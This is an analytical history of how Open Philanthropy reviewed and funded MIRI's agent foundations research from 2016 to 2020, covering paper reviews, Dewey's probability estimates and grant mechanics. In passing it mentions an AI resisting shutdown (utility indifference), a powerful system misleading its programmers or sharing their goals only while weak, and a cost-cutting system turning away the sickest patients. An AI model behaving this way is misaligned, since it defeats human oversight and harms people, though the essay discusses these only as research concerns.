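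Both advisers on the HOL paper wanted it to address an obstacle that real AI systems would meet. They expected such systems to reason mainly by heuristics or by weighing evidence, and to use logic only as one tool among others. In that case, a system could judge its own reliability much as people judge theirs, without proving anything. One adviser added that there were easier ways to avoid the obstacle even for a system that relied on proofs. Its designers could add enough axioms for a fixed number of generations, or let it improve only certain modules.

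Soares agreed that advanced AI would almost certainly not be based on logic. MIRI used logic, he wrote, because it was the main tool mathematics had for handling claims like "this program outputs 7". He argued that a heuristic approximating an unworkable method will probably not work well either. MIRI had tried the modular approach and found it did not help, and he thought a fixed number of generations would treat the symptom without explaining the underlying problem. MIRI's researchers usually chose problems by asking how they would design a safe system with a computer the size of Jupiter and looking for steps they could not take even then, rather than by imagining a disaster and working backwards.

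The advisers also preferred research on systems like those people were already building. The adviser on *Inductive Coherence* thought that studying something like AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, would easily produce stronger results of the same type. This adviser cited as a model of good research the work on Q-learning, a standard way for a program to learn the value of its options by trial and error. Researchers had found that the method systematically overestimates those values, developed a corrected version called double Q-learning, and shown that the correction improved modern systems.

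Soares thought this was good research too, but expected the machine learning community to do it without MIRI. He suspected that the real disagreement was over whether basic research could change the kind of AI people build, as the move from expert systems to deep learning had, and whether safety required such a change. The advisers' test makes sense for someone who expects the next systems to resemble the present ones, but it counts against MIRI's plan from the start, because MIRI hoped to help create a different kind of system.

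Several reviewers asked how the methods would behave with limited computing power. The adviser on *Inductive Coherence* pointed out that a program could satisfy the paper's conditions and still be certain of something false, as long as it would correct the mistake with more time. The adviser added that a program that missed many patterns could be safe if it was suitably uncertain. An outside reviewer of the other paper called it "rather intriguing if not self-defeating" to assume unlimited computing power when the question arises from a lack of it.

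Soares answered that MIRI was not looking for practical algorithms. The existing ideal methods of learning from evidence could not run on any computer, so to him "doubly exponential" mainly meant "computable", which was progress. This is a reasonable measure of progress on MIRI's agenda, but it does not answer the adviser's point, because a guarantee about the distant future does not cover the moment when a system has to act.

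If a result had no direct use, the advisers looked for insights that might carry over to other problems. This was the hardest test to apply objectively. The adviser on *Inductive Coherence* wrote that the paper did not "feel to my aesthetic" like a deep result that would illuminate other things, but thought it very possible that they had misjudged it. The same adviser found it more promising that MIRI now had two notions of good reasoning, one in each paper, and was struggling to reconcile them.

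Soares said this conflict was the whole point, and that he did not find either paper especially compelling on its own. One method respected logical relations between statements and the other learned statistical patterns, and the simplest ways of doing each turned out to be incompatible. Attempts to combine them led to logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues published that September. So the adviser had noticed the most fruitful part of the work, but gave it little weight in a review of a single paper.

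### Whether good theory should look difficult

Outside reviewers had to estimate how hard each result would be for someone else to obtain. Eliezer Yudkowsky had objected to this kind of test before the reviews began, in an email that Soares later published in part. He expected any technique people could really use in a safe AI to have a very simple core that might take three paragraphs to explain. A reviewer who had not spent five years on the problem would think, "Oh I could have thought of that."

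Yudkowsky thought that most of the benefit to the world came from stating problems clearly enough for people to see that they were open. His example was an AI's off switch. People joke that it might be dangerous to be the person holding it, but turning that joke into a research problem takes some thought. The problem, known as utility indifference, is roughly how to design an AI that has no incentive either to prevent its shutdown or to cause it. Stuart Armstrong's first solution completely failed, but Yudkowsky still considered it a lot of progress, because anyone who had seen it would know better than to ignore the problem. He wrote that where MIRI's solutions looked hard, its researchers were "flailing around" in a subject they did not yet understand.

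If Yudkowsky was right, reviewers should not have counted the ease of *Asymptotic Convergence* against it or given the HOL paper much credit for its technical difficulty. But many useless ideas are simple too, so a judge who ignores difficulty needs another standard. Yudkowsky proposed clarity about open problems, and the reviewed papers did not do well on that either. The adviser on *Inductive Coherence* found nothing in the paper to suggest that it was about safety, and the adviser on *Asymptotic Convergence* was not entirely sure what obstacle MIRI had in mind. In MIRI's defence, these papers were for specialists in other fields, and Soares remembered the HOL paper as leaving out the AI motivation entirely.

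The two estimates for *Asymptotic Convergence* suggest that difficulty was hard to measure. Open Philanthropy wrote in its account of the next grant, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017), that it had not given more in 2016 partly because it had trouble evaluating the technical quality of MIRI's research.

### Soares's forecasts

Before the reviews, Beckstead asked MIRI to predict them. Soares estimated the chances that an outside reviewer would consider each paper "good", "meh" or "bad", and warned that he had not thought very hard about the numbers. The reviewers did not use these labels, so the last column is an interpretation of what they wrote.

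| Paper | Good | Meh | Bad | Published outside reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 10% | 65% | 25% | One good |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | One bad, one meh |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 8% | 57% | 35% | Two bad |

Soares's figures imply that about three of the five reviews would be "meh". On this reading only one was, so opinions were stronger in both directions than he expected. The HOL paper did much better than he forecast, reaching an outcome he had given a one-in-ten chance. *Asymptotic Convergence* did worse than he forecast. On his figures, the chance of two bad reviews was about 12% if the reviewers' opinions were independent, and at most 35% if they always agreed.

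Soares's written comments help explain the surprise over HOL. He expected most reviewers not to understand the paper, a few to find it very cool, and a few to dismiss it as impossible because of "something something Gödel". Open Philanthropy struggled to find a suitable reviewer, and the one it found knew the field well enough to explain exactly which part of the task is still possible under Gödel's theorems. A less specialised reader might well have written the review Soares predicted. Because there was only one outside review, nobody can tell how much of the paper's success was due to the choice of reviewer.

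He was more accurate about the content of the criticism. For *Inductive Coherence*, he predicted that reviewers would accept the mathematics but wonder what problem it solved and what applications it had. For *Asymptotic Convergence*, he predicted complaints that MIRI had ignored standard simplifications, and both an outside reviewer and an adviser made them. He was most clearly wrong about errors, having said he would be quite surprised if anybody found serious technical flaws.

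MIRI's director expected little outside praise for any of the three papers before the reviewers had read them. But Open Philanthropy said MIRI considered the five pieces of work among its best.

### The missing paper

Soares expected outsiders to like *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* best. The paper, by Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein, appeared at a 2016 conference on uncertainty in AI. It is about players who learn to predict one another during a game. This learning works only if each player starts by giving some probability to the strategy that the others are really using. That condition, called the "grain of truth", is hard to guarantee when every player is reasoning about players as sophisticated as itself.

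Open Philanthropy did not explain in its account of the grant why it left this paper out. It had wanted to avoid work that Christiano might have helped to write, and he had co-written an earlier paper on the same line of research, though not this one. Cotton-Barratt (2016), in *Why I'm donating to MIRI this year*, wrote that he was impressed by MIRI's theoretical foundation for classical game theory, and suggested that a co-author's role as an adviser might be why Open Philanthropy had not reviewed it. If so, a sensible precaution against a conflict of interest excluded some of the work most likely to impress outsiders.

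Open Philanthropy also published separate reviews of two papers that Soares had counted as one result, and the outside reviewers' form had no question about how one result related to another. Soares thought that a theoretical computer scientist of Scott Aaronson's calibre would probably get at least a little excited about *Asymptotic Convergence* after seeing it beside *Inductive Coherence*, but that it would take "a fairly peculiar person" to be excited by it alone. Separate reviews suited the HOL paper, which stood on its own, but were a poor way to assess two papers whose authors were mainly interested in why the two did not fit together.

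### Can reviews of papers measure theory-building?

Cotton-Barratt, who knew several of MIRI's staff and had decided to donate to the institute, went further and called Open Philanthropy's comparison with one to three years of an unsupervised graduate student's work "bemusingly unfair". He could believe the papers matched the output of some of the most talented doctoral students in mathematics at Oxford, but he thought the wording implied a much lower standard. He also thought it was easier to make quick progress on the details of an established field than to find good foundations for a new one. In his view, much of MIRI's achievement was to give problems a technical form, after which the solutions were sometimes not hard. He wondered whether the reviewers had looked mainly at the solutions.

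Jacob Steinhardt, who said in the comments that he had been one of the reviewers, replied that he and at least some of the others cared a lot about theory-building. He pointed to the outside reviews, in which one reviewer had asked why the conditions in *Inductive Coherence* were the right ones, and another had asked whether the forecasting problem in *Asymptotic Convergence* was a good model of predicting computations. Both questions are about definitions, not the difficulty of the proofs. Steinhardt also argued that nobody can judge a definition separately from the theory built on it.

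Cotton-Barratt accepted that the review had been significantly concerned with theory-building. On the published evidence, Steinhardt was right about this, since the reviewers' longest objections are about what the definitions leave out. Steinhardt's second argument is harder to apply to a new field, because a definition may appear two or three papers before the theory that justifies it. The two papers on logical uncertainty, for example, came five months before the theory that justified them.

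Anna Salamon, a member of MIRI's board, drew on the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who argued that a young science goes through a period in which no work wins general acceptance. She thought the whole field of AI safety was still in this period, and that even good research could take years to be recognised by everyone in the field. She concluded that funders should give researchers enough security to follow their own judgement, because outside evaluations were unreliable at this stage. Cotton-Barratt agreed with much of this but thought MIRI put too little effort into explaining the foundations of its work. He wrote that researchers who try to explain an idea clearly often find that they don't understand it as well as they thought.

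By the end of the exchange, Cotton-Barratt and Steinhardt mostly differed over what to conclude when a group cannot explain why its work matters. Cotton-Barratt was inclined to give MIRI the benefit of the doubt, partly because its researchers had once failed to convince him that decision theory was relevant to AI safety, then succeeded more than a year later. He described Open Philanthropy as more sceptical, taking the view that if MIRI could not clearly express the value of the work, there might not be much value in it.

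## Daniel Dewey's 2017 assessment of agent foundations

In 2016 Open Philanthropy published only high-level reasons for its doubts about MIRI's research and planned to say more later. Daniel Dewey, who was then leading its work on technical AI safety, explained his own doubts about HRAD in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017). All the reviewed papers belonged to HRAD, which is part of agent foundations. The essay appears to be the fullest published account by anyone at Open Philanthropy of how they judged a theoretical research agenda.

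Dewey posted the assessment on a discussion site for the effective altruism community as a snapshot of his own beliefs. Colleagues, technical advisers and MIRI staff had already commented on a draft, and many of them disagreed with its arguments or probabilities, sometimes for incompatible reasons. He thought parts of it were very likely wrong, though he did not know which. He did not revise it heavily because he wanted people outside a small circle to be able to correct him.

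### MIRI's case in Dewey's words

Dewey and his colleagues had spent over 100 hours trying to write down detailed arguments for HRAD. The results did not seem to capture MIRI's views very well, and they did not persuade him or other staff. He fell back on a simpler argument, which he and Karnofsky had worded themselves:

1. Advanced AI will change the world enormously, and with many plausible systems, people will lose the ability to intervene once the system is capable enough.
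2. Designers who have no satisfying description of how an AI system should reason and decide will probably make many mistakes.
3. Even small mistakes in the design are likely to produce catastrophic misalignment.
4. Designers without such a description are therefore likely to cause a catastrophe, so the safe route to advanced AI begins with finding one.

The argument does not depend on AI going wrong in any particular way. Dewey understood it as a case for basic science, in which researchers pursue a question because they find the existing explanations unsatisfying. Such work has often led to unpredictable discoveries, and his examples included Maxwell, Einstein and Turing.

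Dewey agreed that there may be a point after which nobody can intervene. He also agreed that some plausible design mistakes would be catastrophic, which is a weaker claim than that even small ones probably would be. And he agreed that people should be very worried about an advanced AI system unless they have a description of what it is doing that gives them confidence in it. He disagreed about whether HRAD was likely to provide that description.

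### What the three numbers mean

Dewey gave three probabilities for HRAD, each with different assumptions:

| Estimate | Chance of what? | Assumptions | Main sources of judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 25% | HRAD's descriptions can be usefully applied to early advanced AI | HRAD produces such descriptions (implied) | Dewey's reading and his conversations with researchers |
| About 20% | HRAD significantly helps people build aligned AI | HRAD is mature, and there is relatively little other alignment research | The same, plus the 2016 reviewers and advisers |
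| About 10% | The same | HRAD is mature, and there is a reasonable amount of other alignment research | The same, plus Christiano's writing |

Dewey considered the 10% figure the relevant one for decisions. He did not show how he calculated it, and he put question marks after some of his estimates. If HRAD can help only where it applies, the drop from 25% to 20% implies that applicable work would have about an 80% chance of helping significantly when little else was available. The drop from 20% to 10% implies that alternatives would make HRAD unnecessary in half the cases where it would otherwise help.

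Dewey also put about a 75% chance on other research looking more promising than HRAD, so one might expect the second drop to be larger. If he had meant a 75% chance that other research would leave HRAD with nothing to add, and the two chances were independent, 20% would have fallen to 5%. Perhaps he thought HRAD might still add something even if an alternative was more promising.

MIRI's confidence may also have kept Dewey's credence in HRAD higher. Dewey wrote that MIRI's researchers were thoughtful and had a good record of thinking about AI risk, and that their optimism significantly raised the lowest credence he was willing to give HRAD. He thought it would be a mistake to assign a chance as low as 1% to their being closer to the truth than he was. He thus counted the researchers' belief in their work as evidence for it, separately from their arguments. He did not say what his minimum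 credence was, or whether his other arguments would have taken him below it.

Dewey's 10% estimate also does not account for the chance that HRAD would never mature. If HRAD had a one-in-three chance of maturing, for example, the overall probability of it helping would be about 3%. Dewey was estimating how much the agenda would reduce risk if it succeeded, and did not factor in the 2016 finding that MIRI had made limited progress.

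### Why he thought HRAD would probably not apply

Dewey said HRAD aimed to find a set of axioms that completely describes some aspect of reasoning, with each axiom chosen because it is desirable in itself or has desirable consequences. He had not found any case where such a description helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system.

The closest precedents were Solomonoff induction and AIXI. Solomonoff induction is an ideal method of prediction that considers every explanation a computer program could express and favours the simpler ones. AIXI adds a rule for choosing actions, giving a complete description of an agent with unlimited computing power. Two very accomplished machine learning researchers had told Dewey that AIXI was a useful source of inspiration. He thought logical uncertainty might inspire people in the same way, a much weaker claim than MIRI's.

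He also worried that HRAD's ideal methods would need too much computation, and that practical approximations would lose most of the properties that made the ideals attractive. He had not gathered evidence on this. Even an accurate description of a system might not be useful. For example, someone could perhaps show that a neural network trained to predict its next input approximates Solomonoff induction without learning anything about how the network might fail.

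A large part of Dewey's 25% came from the possibility that advanced AI would not look much like the AI of 2017, and he did not know how to get much evidence about HRAD's usefulness in that case. For AI similar to existing systems, he thought attempts to apply complete axiomatic descriptions to real systems would be very informative and were the most likely way for his estimate to rise. He suggested AlphaGo as an example in the comments. It has to evaluate positions whose consequences follow from the rules of Go but take too long to work out, so it faces a form of logical uncertainty, and perhaps HRAD could help explain how such a system might fail.

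Dewey's test gave MIRI a more definite standard to meet than Open Philanthropy had with its 2016 grant, when it asked for a "stronger case" for the agenda's relevance. Dewey expected AI to develop from existing methods, so a theory meant for a very different kind of system could fail his test and still be right about that system.

One commenter questioned whether a theory had to be complete to be useful, and compared HRAD to temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must eventually happen. Programs that share data often fail because they change it in the wrong order or wait for one another forever. Engineers can use temporal logic to specify how such programs should take turns, even though it does not describe the rest of the software, such as its interface or memory use. HRAD might similarly help with part of an AI system's design. Dewey called the comparison interesting,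 but nobody in the thread gave the example he was missing, an AI system that HRAD had helped to design or repair.

### The missing advocates

Dewey also doubted HRAD because few AI researchers strongly supported it. He would have expected a reasonable number of them to recognise good basic science about AI, even if it was not to their usual taste, and to show more interest if the work applied to systems like those they were building. He did not know how many advocates would change his mind, and said it would depend on who they were and why they were interested.

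Researchers might instead have ignored good ideas for social reasons, because MIRI was outside academia and wrote about its work in an unfamiliar way. Dewey thought this explained some of the indifference but not all of it, since other topics that MIRI had promoted were doing well despite the same disadvantages. Researchers and students at the Center for Human-Compatible AI were publishing on how to specify what an AI system should value and on corrigibility, which is roughly an AI system's willingness to accept correction. Stuart Russell had made the alignment problem a central theme of his work.

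Dewey also argued that if the 2016 reviewers had been reacting to MIRI's style, their reviews would have been careless and dismissive. He found their descriptions of the papers generally thoughtful and, as far as he could tell, accurate. The published reviews only partly support this, since two of the outside reviewers had partly misunderstood the papers. Dewey was only moderately confident about the outside reviewers, but much more confident that the technical advisers' opinions came from their knowledge and research taste, because he had talked with them at length. He called the advisers' assessment "probably the single biggest data point" in this part of his argument.

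### Why he trusted philosophers' praise

Dewey then described a case in which he had reasoned the other way. MIRI had worked on decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally, and focused on choices that are logically connected to other things in the world. For example, an agent might have to decide whether to cooperate with an exact copy of itself that faces the same choice. The agent cannot cause the copy to cooperate, but the copy will follow the same reasoning. Dewey was "pretty sure" that MIRI's work on such problems was a very significant step forward for philosophy.

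Professional philosophers were much less enthusiastic than he would have expected for work that good, but he discounted their indifference. He relied mostly on conversations with a very small number of philosophers who he knew had evaluated the work seriously. The absence of good objections gave him some further support, and his own reading added a little more. If those philosophers had judged the work unfavorably and there had been good objections to it, he would have discarded his own opinion.

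If social barriers could hide good work from philosophers, they could also hide it from AI researchers. Dewey agreed that this was plausible in advance, but he had no comparable group of AI researchers who had studied HRAD closely and been impressed. His technical advisers, the outsiders he considered best qualified, were mostly unimpressed. So in both fields he trusted the few people who had looked carefully over the many who had not.

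This is a good answer to the charge of inconsistency, but it depends on how Dewey found his experts. Philosophers who spend time on an obscure theory from outside their profession probably already found it promising. Open Philanthropy's advisers were mostly committed to another approach. Dewey did not name the philosophers, so readers could not check whether they were any more independent of MIRI than the advisers were of machine learning. Christiano's greater optimism about MIRI also complicates the contrast.

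The philosophers judged whether MIRI had produced good philosophy, while the advisers' most important question in 2016 was whether more results like MIRI's would make AI safer. Dewey listed decision theory among HRAD's topics, but none of the papers that Open Philanthropy sent to reviewers in 2016 was mainly about it. So by his own account, part of HRAD was very good theory that most of the relevant profession had overlooked.

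Dewey's refusal to discount AI researchers' opinions is more convincing as an argument about HRAD's applications than about its quality as science. AI researchers are well placed to say whether a theory describes the systems they build. Their lack of interest is weaker evidence that HRAD is poor basic science, because Dewey thought the same kind of evidence had misled him about decision theory. The distinction makes little difference to his figures, since this argument seems to account for only the drop from 25% to 20%.

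### The alternative he preferred

The larger drop, from 20% to 10%, came mainly from an approach Dewey called "learning to reason from humans". AI systems usually learn to make decisions as a by-product of training for something else, such as a high score. Under this approach, developers would train a system directly to reason in ways that match human demonstrations or that people approve of. For example, a system rewarded only for cutting a hospital's costs might learn to turn away the sickest patients. A system that had successfully learned to reason from humans could reach that plan only through steps that people would endorse.

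Such a system would also need to recognise when it was in an unfamiliar situation or unsure that people would approve, so that it could act cautiously and consult them more often. Dewey did not think this required a perfect model of human judgement. He quoted Christiano's argument that even a very rough understanding of people is enough to tell that they would not approve of being killed, and that a system with roughly the right idea would ask its users what to do and avoid manipulating them. They could then help it correct its remaining errors.

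Dewey thought this approach fit naturally with existing AI research. He also thought it would cope better with surprises, because a system could learn human rules of thumb and sanity checks, whereas HRAD relied on researchers to notice and solve every critical problem in advance. If the lack of a deeper theory proved dangerous, he expected some of the resulting failures to appear in weaker systems, where safety researchers would probably notice them. He acknowledged that some failures might appear only in extremely capable systems, and that earlier warnings might be too rare or come too late.

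Dewey described these arguments as "pretty loose" and said that very little work had been done on whether a system much more powerful than a human would be harder to align if its reasoning were learned. He thought parts of HRAD, such as a theory of logical uncertainty, might even be necessary for learning from humans to work. The discovery of serious problems with learning from humans would make him more optimistic about HRAD, but also more pessimistic about technical alignment work in general.

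Dewey's views here drew heavily on Christiano's writing, although he did not claim to represent all of Christiano's approach. Christiano influenced the assessment of MIRI in opposite directions. Christiano's optimism had made Open Philanthropy less sure of its 2016 verdict, but his research programme was now Dewey's main reason for halving the estimate of HRAD's value.

### Soares's reply

In the comments on the essay, Soares called Dewey's version of the argument a decent summary, but changed the premise about small mistakes. He worried that choices which seem small early in a design can make an advanced AI system extremely hard to align later, though he did not expect such a system to need perfect code or a proof of safety. He compared these choices to an early-1970s decision about the programming language C, which marks the end of a piece of text with a special character rather than storing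 the text's length at the beginning. Decades later, this was still a major source of security flaws.

Soares also thought most serious flaws would not lead directly to catastrophe. Usually the system would not work, or it would be so obviously misaligned that its developers would know not to release it. A careful team might then be unable to fix the problem in a reasonable amount of time. He expected such flaws to be hard to repair late in development, when a team without a good theory would have to rely on guesswork and trial and error.

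He was less concerned with unknown problems than Dewey had suggested, and said MIRI often thought about kinds of failure that were easy to foresee. But his example was logical uncertainty, which MIRI studied because any realistic reasoner would have to deal with it, not because ignoring it would cause a particular disaster. Dewey found this confusing, since MIRI seemed to have chosen this research without a concrete failure in mind. According to a further comment on MIRI's behalf, problems and failures usually did not match one to one. MIRI expected, for instance, that a powerful system might have reasons to mislead its programmers, or that its goal might match theirs only while it was weak. It thought a better general understanding of reasoning should make many such failures easier to address.

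On the lack of precedents, Soares suggested that AIXI had little influence partly because it combined ideas the field already used. He thought the work of Shannon, Turing and Bayes offered better examples of useful basic theory. Machine learning researchers still use Bayesian arguments to justify their methods, even when they cannot do the full calculation. He hoped a good theory of logical uncertainty would be useful in the same way.

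The reply made MIRI's case more plausible, because a theory can guide engineers without describing a whole machine, but no easier for a funder to check. Bayes's theorem is a convincing example because people now know its uses, and Soares did not name any part of HRAD that had already helped anyone in a comparable way.

### Had Christiano's approach faced enough criticism?

Wei Dai, an independent writer on decision theory and AI safety, objected to the comparison with Christiano. Dai considered Christiano's approach one of the most promising, but worried that it looked better than MIRI's only because fewer people had looked for flaws in it. Dai estimated that it had received at most a tenth as much online discussion. Some people, including MIRI staff, had apparently examined it without writing down their criticisms, and Christiano seemed to be the only person working on it who could answer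 questions.

Christiano agreed with the basic point but thought the greater concreteness of his own work might more than make up for it. He was already writing code and pseudocode that people could criticise in detail, while MIRI's long-term proposals were vaguer and gave critics less to criticise. He also argued that MIRI would eventually face many of the same problems he did. Logical induction, for example, could be unreliable in ways similar to machine learning.

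Christiano extended this argument to capability amplification, the part of his plan that would organise many short pieces of human-level work into something more capable. He wrote that MIRI also had to break thinking into small steps, but that its steps had to be simple enough to program explicitly, while his only had to be simple enough for a person. He concluded that a solution to MIRI's problem would also solve his. Dai did not see how, since a theory of ideal agents might describe a search for the action that best satisfies a precisely defined goal, which would not help a person who has no such goal. But Dai accepted that concreteness was a fair consideration, was unsure how to weigh it against the lack of scrutiny, and suggested that someone hold a workshop on Christiano's ideas.

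Steinhardt asked whether the argument should also apply in the other direction, since Christiano had written far less than MIRI to justify his approach. Steinhardt felt he understood Christiano's approach better, despite having spent more time on MIRI's. He had objections to it but expected it to be useful even if they were right. Dai asked whether Steinhardt had written his objections down, because if each reader privately found a different flaw and decided that one flaw was not so bad, nobody would know how many there were.

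Dewey granted that there was "something to this", agreeing that people had done more work on HRAD's problems and on criticising possible solutions. But he thought the difference was much smaller in the arguments for pursuing each approach, and he found Christiano's arguments more solid even though only Christiano was making them. Dewey had struggled to understand any case for HRAD more detailed than the four-step argument in his essay.

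Dai suggested that the case for Christiano's approach might look clear because it had received too little criticism. Christiano aimed to build safe systems that could compete with unsafe ones. If human overseers ruled out a powerful but dangerous technique, a developer with fewer scruples could still use it. Christiano's supporters would need to explain how their system could keep up, and once they did, the case would no longer look so simple. Dai also found notes that Christiano had added to one of his posts from March 2016, saying it was not at all clear that one of his plan's requirements was possible. Dai took this to mean that Christiano had become less optimistic during the year.

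A participant who had followed MIRI since 2011 disagreed that public criticism explained the difference, because they had thought of nearly all their objections to MIRI independently. The only major objection they had not thought of was the one they felt applied most to Christiano's agenda, which rather supports Dai's point about the value of other critics. The participant was more sympathetic to the worry that Christiano's approach, because it resembled ordinary machine learning research, might fail for reasons that everyone trained in that field would miss. Dai then noticed that all four of Open Philanthropy's advisers on the 2016 grant either had a machine learning background or favoured an approach based on it.

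Dai was right that Dewey was comparing a heavily criticised agenda with one that few people had examined. The replies did not remove that problem, because a reader can find an argument clear and solid without having seen the best objections to it. But the dispute could not have made Dewey enthusiastic about HRAD. If he had given no weight to other research, his estimate would have gone back up only to 20%, because his doubts about whether HRAD would apply did not depend on Christiano.

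### From 10% to a level of funding

A 10% chance of significantly helping to make advanced AI safe could justify a lot of spending or very little, depending on what else the money could fund. Dewey considered three other factors.

Dewey expected most of the value of Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants at the time to come from field-building, meaning increasing the number of people who understood both machine learning and the risks from advanced AI. HRAD was much less useful for this because it had attracted so little support from AI researchers. Their lack of interest counted against HRAD both as evidence about the quality of the research and as a limit on what a grant could achieve. Counting it both ways is not wrong in principle, since unpopular research does attract fewer people, but it gave mainstream opinion more influence on the final decision.

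Replaceability favoured HRAD, because other funders and researchers were much more likely to neglect it than other alignment work. If it turned out to be important, Open Philanthropy's support could make a large difference. *Daniel Dewey on MIRI's Highly Reliable Agent Design Work*, a LessWrong post about the essay, includes a similar argument for funding a portfolio of approaches. MIRI's research relied on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring, so supporting it covered a possibility that no one else would have examined.

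MIRI could also expand its HRAD programme if it had more money, whereas in Dewey's experience other technical safety grants took a lot of staff time to arrange.

For field-building reasons, Dewey was significantly more enthusiastic about other technical safety work than about HRAD. But he was "excited to support at least some" HRAD research because it was neglected and he saw a 10% chance that it would matter. He wanted enough of it to continue that people could learn whether it could apply to advanced AI, and that other researchers could encounter it and perhaps become advocates. MIRI's existing size seemed about right for this, and as far as he knew, its staff did not think it was too small to make steady progress. He was ambivalent about recommending that Good Ventures fund MIRI to do more.

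A commenter named Eli suspected that Dewey would have thought MIRI was about the right size whatever its size, and suggested that he imagine it half or twice as large to see whether his answer changed. Eli also thought that as many people as were available should work on a line of research if it had a 10% chance of being instrumental in preventing an existential catastrophe. Dewey did have one reason that depended on MIRI's actual size, which was that its staff seemed to think they could make steady progress with the people they had. But Dewey did not calculate how many researchers or dollars a 10% chance would justify, so someone who accepted all his probabilities could still have argued for a much larger grant.

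## How MIRI's grants grew from 2017 to 2020

In October 2017, although Dewey was ambivalent about paying for MIRI to expand, Open Philanthropy recommended giving it $3.75 million over three years. That was $1.25 million a year, two and a half times the 2016 rate. By 2020, the annual rate was almost nine times what it had been in 2016. The only new evidence about the research that Open Philanthropy cited for these increases was a review by someone it did not name.

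### The anonymous reviewer

The review covered logical induction, MIRI's market-based method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. Only Dewey and Christiano had assessed it for the 2016 grant, but MIRI had since published it, so Open Philanthropy could now show it to anyone.

Open Philanthropy called the new review "very positive" and said it came from a machine learning researcher with three qualifications:

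- The researcher was interested in AI safety.
- At least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers rated them as outstanding.
- The machine learning community generally regarded them as outstanding.

Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone who met these criteria about as well as the reviewer did and was about as excited about MIRI's technical work. It did not say which adviser had vouched for the reviewer.

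The adviser's rating is the hardest of the three criteria to interpret. The community's opinion already covered the reviewer's general ability, so the rating presumably reflected something else, such as confidence in their research taste. It also gave the advisers some influence over whose praise counted. A logician who loved the paper would have failed the third criterion, and a respected machine learning researcher whom no adviser rated highly would have failed the second, even if they understood logical induction well.

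Most of the advisers doubted MIRI's agenda, but the approval of a single adviser was enough, and it may have come from Christiano, the most optimistic of the four in 2016. This filter may therefore not have excluded MIRI's sympathisers, which makes the favourable review less convincing than it would be if they had been excluded. The adviser had also rated the researcher, not the paper, and could have disagreed with the review.

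Open Philanthropy also did not report how many people it had asked. If ten qualified researchers each had an independent 10% chance of being excited by MIRI's work, there would be about a 65% chance that at least one of them was. A funder who kept looking would therefore probably find an enthusiast even if most experts were unimpressed.

Open Philanthropy's conclusion was modest enough to hold despite this problem. It said that the balance of its advisers' opinions and arguments still left it sceptical of the value of MIRI's research. But it now found the case "much more robust" that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable", given how different it was from other work on AI safety. One well-informed enthusiast, even among several sceptics, is reasonable evidence for a claim like that.

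Dewey's estimate of 10% was arguably a nontrivial chance too, so he and Open Philanthropy did not clearly disagree about the research. They disagreed about how much money such a chance justified. Open Philanthropy added that it would not generally offer a lab a comparable grant because of one such review. The review mattered in combination with Open Philanthropy's 2016 arguments for funding MIRI.

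### Half of MIRI's budget

Open Philanthropy's other main reason for the increase was that it had recommended several more grants in AI safety by late 2017, so it was less worried than in 2016 that a large grant to MIRI would look like too strong an endorsement. This would have removed one obstacle to a bigger grant even without logical induction or a new review.

According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), the grant of $1.25 million a year was half of MIRI's own conservative estimate of what it could usefully spend each year from 2018 to 2020. Open Philanthropy usually avoided providing more than half of an organisation's funding, because the organisation could become fragile and lose its independence. It made the increase conditional on MIRI's ability to raise the other half elsewhere.

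Because Open Philanthropy had decided to pay for half, the exact amount depended on MIRI's own forecast of how much it could use. An estimate of $4 million a year would have implied $2 million from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy would consider giving more later if MIRI could use it, the extra spending seemed valuable enough, and other donors also gave more.

The condition about other donors could check Open Philanthropy's judgement, since MIRI had to persuade someone else too. The check would be weaker if those donors gave because they assumed Open Philanthropy had already examined MIRI closely.

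### A committee that averaged its votes

In 2019, Open Philanthropy stopped relying on a single program officer to recommend the size of grants to MIRI and several other large grantees in the effective altruism community. Instead, the Committee for Effective Altruism Support, made up of staff and outside advisers, would set the amounts. In *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, Karnofsky called the new approach an experiment.

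Open Philanthropy said that as these organisations grew, it had struggled to decide how much to give each one. It also had trouble understanding their strengths, weaknesses and impact well enough to hold them accountable, given how much of their funding it provided. It hoped that involving more people would make its judgements less idiosyncratic.

Before voting, members discussed how much more money each organisation could use, and they could choose to save part of the budget for later. Open Philanthropy then averaged the votes. An invented committee of three, with $12 million to allocate, might vote like this:

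| Member | Theory institute | Community group | Saved for later |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | $6 million | $6 million |
| B | $1 million | $8 million | $3 million |
| C | $8 million | $1 million | $3 million |
| Average | $3 million | $5 million | $4 million |

The theory institute receives $3 million, although no member chose that figure and two of the three think it is too much. If the committee needed consensus, A could insist on giving nothing, and C would have to change A's mind or accept a small compromise. Because the committee averages its members' figures instead, C can raise the grant without persuading anyone, by about 33 cents for each dollar C adds to their own figure.

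Averaging therefore helps an organisation that a few people rate very highly and most people doubt. Judging by the earlier reviews, MIRI was such an organisation. Open Philanthropy said it wanted to preserve its "hits-based philosophy", under which a funder accepts many failures for the sake of a few very large successes. But a member who expects low votes from colleagues can exaggerate their own vote to raise the average, though there is no public evidence that anyone on the committee did this.

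Open Philanthropy appears never to have published the members' names. Its description of the committee names no one, and its accounts of the grants to MIRI list only the committee as grant investigator. So does its *Centre for Effective Altruism — General Support (2021)*, about a $7.5 million award to another of the committee's grantees. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Christiano or any of the other 2016 advisers had a vote, or whether any voting member could follow MIRI's mathematics. Open Philanthropy described the members as knowledgeable about "the relevant organizations", which does not imply that they could judge a proof.

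### Working out the annual rate

In its first round, in February 2019, the committee gave MIRI $2,112,500 over two years, on top of what remained of the 2017 grant. In November, Open Philanthropy added $540,000, bringing the total to the $2,652,500 recorded in Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*. In February 2020, the committee awarded another $7,703,750 over two years.

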